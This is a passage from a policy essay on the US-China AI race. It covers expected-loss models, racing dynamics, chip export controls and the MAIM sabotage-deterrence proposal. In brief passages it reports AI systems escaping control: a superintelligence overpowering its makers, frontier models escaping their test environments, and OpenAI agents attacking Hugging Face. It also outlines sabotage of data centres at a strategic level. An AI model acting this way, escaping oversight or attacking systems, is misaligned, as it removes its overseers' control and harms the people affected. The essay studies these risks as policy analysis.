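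Other research suggests that China is concentrating on using AI. The USCC staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) describes a cycle in which Chinese factories adopt AI and generate industrial data, which developers use to improve the next systems. Because open models need less compute to run, this advantage depends less and less on having the best chips. In August 2026 the Commission added that China is systematically collecting data from companies and machines that is unavailable on the internet and useful for training robots and self-driving cars. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the pattern to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy priorities, and finds Chinese developers "racing along other axes of progress".

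As of late 2026, the public evidence shows Chinese companies that hope to build AGI and a state that supports AI in general, especially in industry, but no state crash programme for AGI. There could be a secret one, although Katzke and Futerman think it would need data centres that are easy to see from outside the country.

The Commission is poorly placed to find out. In July 2026 it sent its first delegation to China in seven years, and Kuiken complained that it could not get many of the meetings it requested. According to 观察者网, Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, told reporters that Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in policymaking rather than a neutral fact-finder.

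The public evidence that America wants to race is better than the evidence that China does. Chinese analysts can read the Commission's recommendation, Wright's speeches and reports of congressional hearings. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a hearing in June 2026 at which both parties supported keeping the American lead.

### An expected-loss calculation

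Kuiken fears a Chinese victory and his critics fear a catastrophe, and to compare these fears one has to put them on the same scale. Count a catastrophe, such as human extinction, as a loss of 1 and a safe American victory as 0. Suppose that a Chinese victory costs 0.28, and that the United States has a 0.8 chance of winning if it races and a 0.5 chance if it slows down alone. Then:

Expected loss = (chance of winning × risk if we win) + (chance of losing × 0.28)

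The inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and the point of the exercise is to see which ones matter.

Someone who thinks the warnings are baseless might put the risk at 0.001 whether America races or not. The loss is then about 0.057 if America races and about 0.141 if it slows down. With these inputs, America should race if the danger really is that small.

Now suppose that hurrying makes AI more dangerous, so that racing carries a risk of 0.20 and slowing down a risk of 0.05. The expected loss is 0.216 from racing and 0.165 from slowing down, so slowing down is now better, even though it makes a Chinese victory much more likely.

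If the risk when slowing down stays at 5%, racing and slowing down are equally bad when the risk from racing is about 13.6%. That figure lies between the median (5%) and mean (16.2%) expert estimates in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Those estimates did not assume a race, so they do not settle which choice is better, but they show that reasonable people could favor either one.

How much safer a slowdown would make AI matters as much as the size of the danger. If going slower did not make AI any safer, racing would be the better choice until the risk reached 0.28, the full loss from a Chinese victory. People who want to slow down therefore have to show that they would use the time to make AI safer.

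The result also depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. With risks of 0.20 and 0.05, racing becomes the better choice again once the harm from a Chinese victory exceeds 0.45. Katzke and Futerman give the extreme example of a government that considers domination by China as bad as extinction. It believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance China will build it. Such a government would build superintelligence and accept a 10% chance of human extinction.

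Racing may also help less than its supporters expect, because China could speed up in response or steal the results. If racing raised America's chance of winning only from 0.5 to 0.6, the break-even risk would fall from about 0.136 to about 0.088.

A third option is for both countries to slow down together. America could then keep its lead and its 0.8 chance of winning, while the risk would fall to 0.05. The expected loss would be 0.096, lower than for either of the other two options.

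| Choice | Chance of winning | Risk if we win | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, tiny danger | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Slow down alone, tiny danger | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.141 |
| Race, larger danger | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.216 |
| Slow down alone, larger danger | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.165 |
| Slow down together, larger danger | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.096 |

The joint figure is probably too high, because it still assigns 0.28 to a Chinese victory, even though China's AI would also be safer if China had slowed down. But China might cheat, and then America would have slowed down alone.

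For someone who puts the risk of racing at 10%, the loss from racing is 0.136, which is less than the loss from slowing down alone. An agreement is still better than racing unless the chance that China secretly breaks it is above about 58%. Many people who reject a one-sided slowdown should therefore want a joint one, even if they don't trust China very much.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

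### How a race produces risk

The calculation assumes the risk is already known, but an older model shows how competition itself can create it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

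The results depend on three quantities. The first is the number of teams, *n*. The second is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The third is the range of possible capabilities, *μ*. Skill mostly decides the race when this range is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when it is small.

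Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times its enmity. But the reduction also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the equilibrium is full safety.

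With *μ* and enmity both at 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams produce 80%. Halving the enmity cuts the risk for five teams to 60% and for two teams to zero. These percentages show how strongly the number of rivals and their hostility can affect the risk, but they are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of *μ*.

The model's most surprising result is that information raises the risk of disaster. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by its enmity, so a leader with a narrow lead over a hated rival takes very few precautions.

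There are exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

The model supports part of the case for a national project. Merging the American companies would reduce the number of teams, and a large lead would let the leader be careful, as Aschenbrenner argued. But a project that Americans call a second Manhattan Project would probably increase enmity with China. If no team knows anyone's capability, going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two teams with an enmity of 1 cuts the risk only from 60% to 50%. If there are three teams at the start instead of five, the risk rises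 from 33% to 50%.

The result about information is a weaker argument against checking carefully on China's progress than it seems. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is racing, so their teams can never discover that a rival is not. Their calculations also leave out agreements, though they suggest agreements as a solution. Outside the model, the information that makes rivals nervous can also show them that there is no race or that the other side is keeping a promise.

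### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke and Futerman wrote a month after the Commission's report, describes three dangers. One is that a superintelligence able to defeat a great power could also defeat its makers. The other two would remain even if the makers kept control.

One is war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China or Russia, both countries would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this, and none of them helps the case for racing:

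- The rivals might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then they would not be racing and America would have no reason to.
- America might keep the project secret, but its power use, construction and recruitment would be hard to hide.
- The rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. America loses its lead if China can steal the research, but keeping the research secure gives China more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

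The other danger is to democracy at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project director or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman say the system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a good soldier refuses illegal orders. They doubt that people working fast and in secret would manage to build it that way. This is the most direct answer to Kuiken, because the project could destroy the American democracy that he wants to put in charge of AGI.

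Because of these dangers, they think the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even quite unreliable inspections could be good enough. But this depends on the high payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

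One reply is that the argument applies only to people who expect superintelligence to bring sudden military dominance. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, and say most American politicians just want to stay ahead in technology generally, which does not require a race to superintelligence. The reply is less useful to the Commission, which asked for a crash project to build AI that surpasses the best human minds at every task.

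A more serious problem is that mutual restraint requires both governments to believe in the danger. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed. But a president who thinks the danger is a hoax will see more to gain from racing alone than from mutual restraint, and will race whatever China does. Chinese leaders who read Trump's posts in September 2026 had a reason to doubt that America would hold back, even if they wanted to hold back themselves. The posturing claim can therefore help cause a dangerous race when powerful people believe it, whether or not it is true.

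Supporters of a national project could also argue that somebody will control superintelligence if anyone builds it, and that an elected government is a better choice than a private company. That is a reasonable argument against leaving AGI to companies, but it is not a reason for the government to hurry.

### Gibbons on the Manhattan Project mindset

Two weeks after Sacks and Trump attacked the idea of slowing down, the nuclear policy scholar Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She examined command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing, and concluded that the US government needs "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

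She thinks the comparison is partly useful for command and control, because it draws attention to how much depends on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The heads of frontier AI companies also decide alone to release models, and those decisions could eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to approve a launch.

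The comparison fails because nuclear weapons and AI models cause harm in different ways. A missile does its damage within half an hour of the order, while an AI model does harm later, when people with access to it use it, for instance, to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Gibbons quotes two other experts who point out that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

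A supporter of a national project could see this as an argument for it, since the government would not have to release its models to the public, and voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But the project would put AGI under the president, who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which is the arrangement Gibbons warns about. Congress could require several people to approve important decisions, but the Commission did not suggest this.

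Mallory Stewart, a former US assistant secretary of state for arms control, told Angry Planet that nuclear danger is "not an evolving risk" in the way AI is, because the underlying capacity of a nuclear weapon doesn't develop by itself. She worries that racing and moving away from regulation will make all the problems with AI worse. AI developers have to learn to control each new model, and in a race they have less time to do it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their warheads from exploding by accident through decades of rivalry, which suggests that competition does not rule out safety, but their engineers were guarding weapons that stayed the same from one year to the next.

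The Manhattan framing also suggests a clear finish, which an AGI project would lack under the Commission's double definition. The wartime scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded in New Mexico. Officials building AGI could declare success when a system matched people or continue until it surpassed them at everything, and a country that fears being second will tend to continue.

Supporters of the phrase "Manhattan Project" can answer that it only means a large, urgent national effort, as it did for the Genesis Mission. A Manhattan Project in that sense need not be a race to AGI. Congress could spend the same money on learning to control advanced AI, and could share some of the results with China without giving up anything it wanted to protect.

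## The dispute over selling AI chips to China

A country can protect its lead in AI by slowing its rival as well as by moving faster itself. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. In 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Nvidia argued publicly over whether to sell China these chips, and much of the argument was about whether the chips are comparable to nuclear weapons.

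### From Davos to Stanford

American policy had already changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered some model weights. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April 2025 the new administration had halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within export limits, but allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more powerful chip. In January 2026 officials began to consider applications case by case.

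Dario Amodei was asked about selling AI chips to China at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) includes the end of the sentence, which many reports left out, where the seller brags that Boeing made the casings. Nvidia says America gains when the world's AI runs on American hardware. Amodei's joke was that it hardly matters who made the casing if the buyer gets the bomb. He was thinking of the AI that the chips might soon run, which he called a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, and which one government or another would control.

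In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Amodei's Boeing line to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy," Huang replied. Patel, who said he was unsure about export controls and was playing devil's advocate, then compared compute to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses but which he said America still doesn't want to send abroad. Huang called this "a lousy analogy". NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea'* presented both replies as answers to Amodei, although the second was about Patel's own comparison.

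Patel compared chips with the material that goes into a weapon, which is easier to defend than Amodei's earlier comparison with finished weapons. Patel said that a chip "is not a nuclear weapon", only something that enables a weapon of a kind. Huang objected that one could say the same about ordinary memory chips or electricity, and that China can make AI chips itself.

Huang returned to the simpler comparison in a guest lecture at Stanford. He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors and that he recommends them to his own children, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody", and he called the analogy "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. This answers the claim that a graphics card is dangerous in itself. But Amodei and Patel were worried about tens of thousands of much more powerful chips working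 together, just as the uranium in ordinary soil becomes a concern only when someone collects and enriches enough of it.

Huang's company, Nvidia, stood to earn billions of dollars from Chinese customers. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the developers who would use the chips. But Amodei criticised Nvidia even though it had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

### What the policy is now

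For months after the January decision, very few H200s went to China. In July a senior commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and in the quarter ending 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips, without explaining why or for how long (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

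Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that Kress had just replaced Huang, who resigned on 12 November amid allegations about his conduct. Huang's arguments about chips have to be judged separately from those allegations.

By then Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing was restricting imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

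Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips over the internet, in data centres outside China. Under a new American rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or stop. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers pass them on to China, though it exempts many American companies operating there.

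Trump and Xi met at a summit in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect and left their disputes over AI chips unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips". Two months earlier, the president had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The government can say both things consistently if it thinks the danger lies only in who owns the technology, but then it must assume the owner will always be able to control it.

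### Why people compare compute with uranium

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that large amounts of compute are detectable, that suppliers can deny chips to particular users, that chips are easy to count, and that very few companies can make them. They also compare compute with uranium.

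The hardest ingredient of an atomic bomb to get is the material, since the basic design has not been much of a secret for decades. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and raising that share to around 90% takes a large industrial plant. For AI, the hardest ingredient to get is chips. Developers can read about one another's methods and copy data, but chips are physical goods that they have to obtain. Patel pointed out that the founders of Chinese AI companies say they are short of compute.

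Enriched uranium and AI chips can both be measured. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium 235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. American export rules measure chips by "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. The November rule applies above a total of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, which score nearly 16,000 each.

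Only a handful of countries enrich uranium on a large scale, and the supply of leading AI chips is similarly concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light. A government that can influence those three companies can influence most of the world's supply, and the United States has kept ASML's best machines out of China.

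The same features would help inspectors count chips under a treaty, but an export control is simpler because it doesn't need the rival's consent.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips are harder to control than uranium. They are not radioactive, so customs officers have no instrument that can pick them out, and restricted chips look much like legal ones. People also buy huge numbers of processors for games, film effects and medical research, so controlling them all as strictly as bomb material would do a great deal of damage. The controls therefore cover only chips above certain limits, which officials have to keep changing.

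They have to move them because chips improve. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's Blackwell chips do 50 times as much as the previous generation, which came out three years earlier. Uranium 235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stolen kilogram is still useful decades later, whereas a smuggled H200 will soon be far behind the frontier. Algorithms also improve, so developers can train a model of a given ability with less compute every year, while a bomb takes about as much uranium as it did a generation ago. Chip controls can therefore delay a particular ability but can't prevent it permanently.

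AI chips, unlike enriched uranium, can be used over the internet. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia without bringing any into China, which is why the United States needed the November rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training models at home and running them on chips abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The most important difference is that each bomb uses up its own uranium, while a frontier model has to be trained only once. Training takes a huge number of chips, but anyone who then gets hold of the weights can copy them in hours. The Biden administration's rule would have put some weights under export control. The United States now has stricter limits on renting out the chips, but the November rule formally removed the classification for weights. Someone with stolen weights would still need chips to run millions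 of copies, so chip controls would still have some effect.

Compute also has no critical mass. With too little uranium there is no nuclear explosion at all, but with less compute a developer gets a somewhat weaker model, or the same model somewhat later. Huang and Patel repeatedly disagreed about this without saying so directly. Huang said that China had already reached the amount needed for the dangers Patel feared, "and beyond", so selling more would change little. Patel said there was no such amount, because any extra compute helps, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang rejected the uranium comparison but reasoned as if chips had a critical mass. Patel's position is more plausible, but it also means that each shipment matters only a little, unlike the sale of a bomb to North Korea.

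### How much time a chip advantage buys

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Call a country's compute, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, its effective compute. Suppose that it grows by a factor *g* every year in both countries, that America always has *R* times as much as China, and that Chinese developers learn of new methods at once. China then reaches each level of ability later than America by

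delay in years = log *R* / log *g*

If America has ten times as much compute and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the delay is one year. If chip sales doubled China's compute, *R* would fall to 5 and the delay to a little over eight months, shortening America's lead by less than four months. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, even the original tenfold advantage would give America a lead of only six months.

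These inputs are illustrative, though Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. The result shows how a lead of years in hardware can shrink to months in models. This helps explain why Amodei could say in Davos that America was "many years ahead" in making chips on the same day that Demis Hassabis, in Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), put Chinese AI just months behind.

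A few months could still be valuable. Patel's example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and Anthropic held it back so that others could repair the flaws first. Patel argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model earlier, it could have exploited the flaws before anyone repaired them. Huang agreed that this would be bad, but he thought Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute that was abundantly available in China. If he was right, the controls had not caused even a few months' delay.

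### Can China make its own chips?

China can make AI chips. Huang told Patel that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, had just had a record year and shipped "millions". Beijing has refused to let in large numbers of H200s, which suggests that it expects its own industry to meet demand, or is willing to accept a shortage while the industry grows.

China's ability to make enough chips is more doubtful. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories use an older generation of manufacturing. Patel put the performance of Huawei's 910C at a third to a half of that of the H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best chip. Huang answered that China has so much spare electricity that it can simply "gang up" more chips. That works for a single project, because Beijing could put much of the country's compute into one training run, but it doesn't raise the country's total compute, which depends on how many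 chips the factories make.

Huang's own claims also conflict. He called China's compute "enormous" but said in the same interview that the United States has 100 times as much as anywhere else. If that is right, China has at most 1% of the American total, a much larger gap than Patel suggested.

Chinese companies' behaviour is better evidence. AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months and that demand was still growing. Others evidently got Nvidia chips without permission. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is roughly a million chips if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Since 2024 US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into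 suspected diversion to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

A million smuggled or diverted chips would weaken both men's arguments. Amodei's depends on export controls that work, and these would have let a great many chips through. Huang's depends on Chinese companies having a good substitute, but companies that had one wouldn't take legal risks and pay middlemen for American chips. The estimate also weakens Huang's assurance, reported by Tom's Hardware, that China's military would avoid American AI technology, because Nvidia can't know who has the chips that arrive through middlemen. Public documents show that Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry bought servers with Nvidia chips.

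Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of the models' progress comes from copying American ones. If so, their quality doesn't prove that Chinese hardware is good enough, and copying finished models may be a way around the chip controls.

### Have the controls backfired?

Huang's argument against the controls applies even if China is short of chips today. He thinks that when the United States shuts Nvidia out of China, Huawei gets Nvidia's customers there and the money to improve its own chips. In his view, Chinese programmers then learn to write for Huawei's chips, China's popular open models run best on them, and other countries buy Huawei's hardware to run those models. He said it would be "a horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

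Patel pointed out that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones sold well in China for years, but Chinese rivals still overtook them there. Huang replied that drivers can easily change cars, whereas developers find it slow and expensive to move to another kind of chip. Patel noted that Anthropic already runs its models on three kinds of chip.

Huang's position seems inconsistent about how hard it is to switch to another kind of chip. If switching is hard, the controls must be holding Chinese developers back now. If it is easy, China won't stay with Nvidia however many chips it buys, and other countries won't be locked in to Huawei. The best reconciliation is that switching is hard but only has to happen once. The controls would then slow China for some years but leave America with a stronger competitor once Chinese developers had switched.

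On that reading, the two sides disagree mainly about timing. Patel spoke of "a few critical years" in which AI will become able to do great harm, and Huang asked which years he meant. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 in exchange for a delay now. But if they expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, they should care more about who supplies the world in 2035.

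The events of 2026 partly test the claim that sales would keep China dependent. Washington offered the H200 and Beijing restricted it, so China seems to want its own chips whatever America does. Huang could answer that China wants them because of the earlier controls, and that no sensible government would rely on a supplier that stopped and restarted sales within three months, as the United States did with the H20. Both explanations fit what happened. But if Huang is right, loosening the controls now comes too late to achieve most of what he hoped for, because Beijing has already decided to develop its own chips.

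### An argument for a lead

Amodei's frightening comparison is about nonproliferation, or who should have advanced AI, and does not argue against building it. A country that refuses to sell nuclear weapons to North Korea normally keeps its own. An advocate of racing can therefore use the comparison as readily as an advocate of caution.

Amodei thinks the controls make caution possible. Jordan Schneider, who writes the *ChinaTalk* newsletter, asked him how they fit with his worries about a race. He answered that if the two countries were level at every stage, both would have good reason to keep pushing ahead, and almost nothing would restrain them. He argued, as he does in his September essay, that a lead would let America slow down without falling behind. But the controls don't commit anyone to using the lead for safety, and export law wouldn't stop an American company from using it to build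 more powerful models sooner.

The controls could also make the rivalry more hostile. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider lead makes the leader more careful only if enmity grows proportionally less than the lead does. Huang may have meant something similar when he said that "victimizing" China was unlikely to make the world safer.

Huang saw the chips as ordinary computing equipment, so he thought America should sell them widely and try to supply every part of the industry in every country. That would spread AI faster, including in China. He still wanted America to lead, and told Patel that the country should always be first and that "we're racing as fast as we can". Amodei, by contrast, compared the chips with nuclear weapons and wanted to keep them from China. Huang thought that comparison was lunacy, but in the same interview he called for something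 close to arms control, with American and Chinese researchers talking to each other and the two countries agreeing on what not to use AI for.

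## Deterrence by sabotage: the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal

Export controls slow a rival's AI by withholding chips, but a government could also attack the rival's AI directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state will sabotage a rival's project before letting it reach dominance through superintelligence, and that if every state expects this, none will try to become dominant that way. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

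### Mutual assured destruction

A state deters a nuclear attack by convincing its enemy that it would inflict unbearable damage in return. To do so, it needs weapons that would survive the attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treat this capability as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence.

Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. The other 50 could still destroy most of the attacker's large cities, so the attack would be suicidal. Nuclear powers put some of their weapons on submarines and on trucks that keep moving so that enough will survive an attack. When both sides have done this, neither can gain by striking first. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats this as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never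 fought a total war.

Retaliation should be as close to certain as possible, but some doubt is tolerable. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders are likely to take even a small chance of catastrophic loss seriously.

If a government's weapons are out of an enemy's reach, as submarines can be, it can also wait to find out whether an alarm is false. During the missile gap, Americans feared that the Soviets could destroy their bombers on the ground. A government in that position has to decide within minutes whether to use its weapons or lose them.

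Each side's population also had to stay exposed to retaliation. A country with very good missile defences might hope to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles fired in return. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union in effect agreed to remain vulnerable to each other by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences.

### A threat to break the project

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. The rival might use it to develop weapons that nobody else could resist, or might lose control of it, which would endanger everybody. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement. A lead of a few months could then grow very quickly.

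The threatened state would respond in steps, beginning with covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a model. It could move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A gradual response gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough.

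Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets for now. Data centres are huge and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips depends on a few fragile links.

Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike a rival's AI project before it is complete. The RAND analyst Mazarr therefore objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference, but say the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid and that American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme is a closer match.

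That comparison is more accurate but less comforting. Attackers had to sabotage and bomb Iran's programme because the threat of attack had not persuaded Iran to give it up. Iran also could not do comparable damage to the United States, whereas China could. If MAIM is a form of pre-emption, the long nuclear peace is not evidence that it would work.

### Is the threat already in force?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI powers, and that states only have to recognise it. This is partly plausible. Spy agencies do watch foreign AI companies, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these agencies routinely prepare cyberattacks on rivals' technology. The Chinese government is also paying attention to the dangers of AI. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September China's internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping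 their test environments, around the time the minister of state security warned about American AI.

But the ability to sabotage a project deters only people who expect sabotage, and the companies don't seem to expect it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that most frontier companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, the activity MAIM is meant to discourage. If a threat from China were already restraining American laboratories, Dario Amodei would have had less need to call for limits in September 2026.

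### Seeing what a rival is doing

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It argues that MAIM would not work as described, mainly because states could not tell when to act. MIRI does not object in principle to using force against dangerous AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that countries enforcing an international moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

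A completed nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a data centre where AI is designing its successor may look from outside just like one answering customers' questions, since both use a lot of power and give off heat. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that bears her name, notes that AI has no visible indicators like missile counts, because the important progress is in data, code and private computing clusters.

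Even developers don't know exactly what their models can do. MIRI points out that they cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model's abilities can improve considerably after training. In July 2026, OpenAI's own alarm took days to reveal that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign spy would have had a harder time finding out.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Its opponent's intelligence service detects 90% of real bids, but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 32% of its alarms would then be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be hitting ordinary AI projects. Even that level of accuracy would be remarkable, given how badly American analysts misjudged Soviet missiles that they could photograph.

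Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the danger through data-centre inspections and technology that reports where chips are.

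They are right that the problem exists anyway, but a doctrine of sabotage gives governments more occasions to act on bad information. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections but is hard to use until inspections show whether anyone has crossed the line. To secure inspections, a state might have to threaten something else its rival values, which MIRI says would be unprecedented and close to blackmail.

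### Agreeing on what would trigger an attack

One example of a red line that Hendrycks has given is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The description is clear, but developers can approach the line in small steps, which strategists call "salami slicing". An AI writes some of the code, then most of it, then chooses some of the experiments, and no single step looks like a reason to start a conflict.

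The line is also very close to the danger. MIRI says a recursion might happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months or years, which they consider plenty of time. Months would be enough for a prepared cyberattack, but the attacker would also need time to detect the recursion, convince its leaders, see whether the first attack had worked and perhaps try again.

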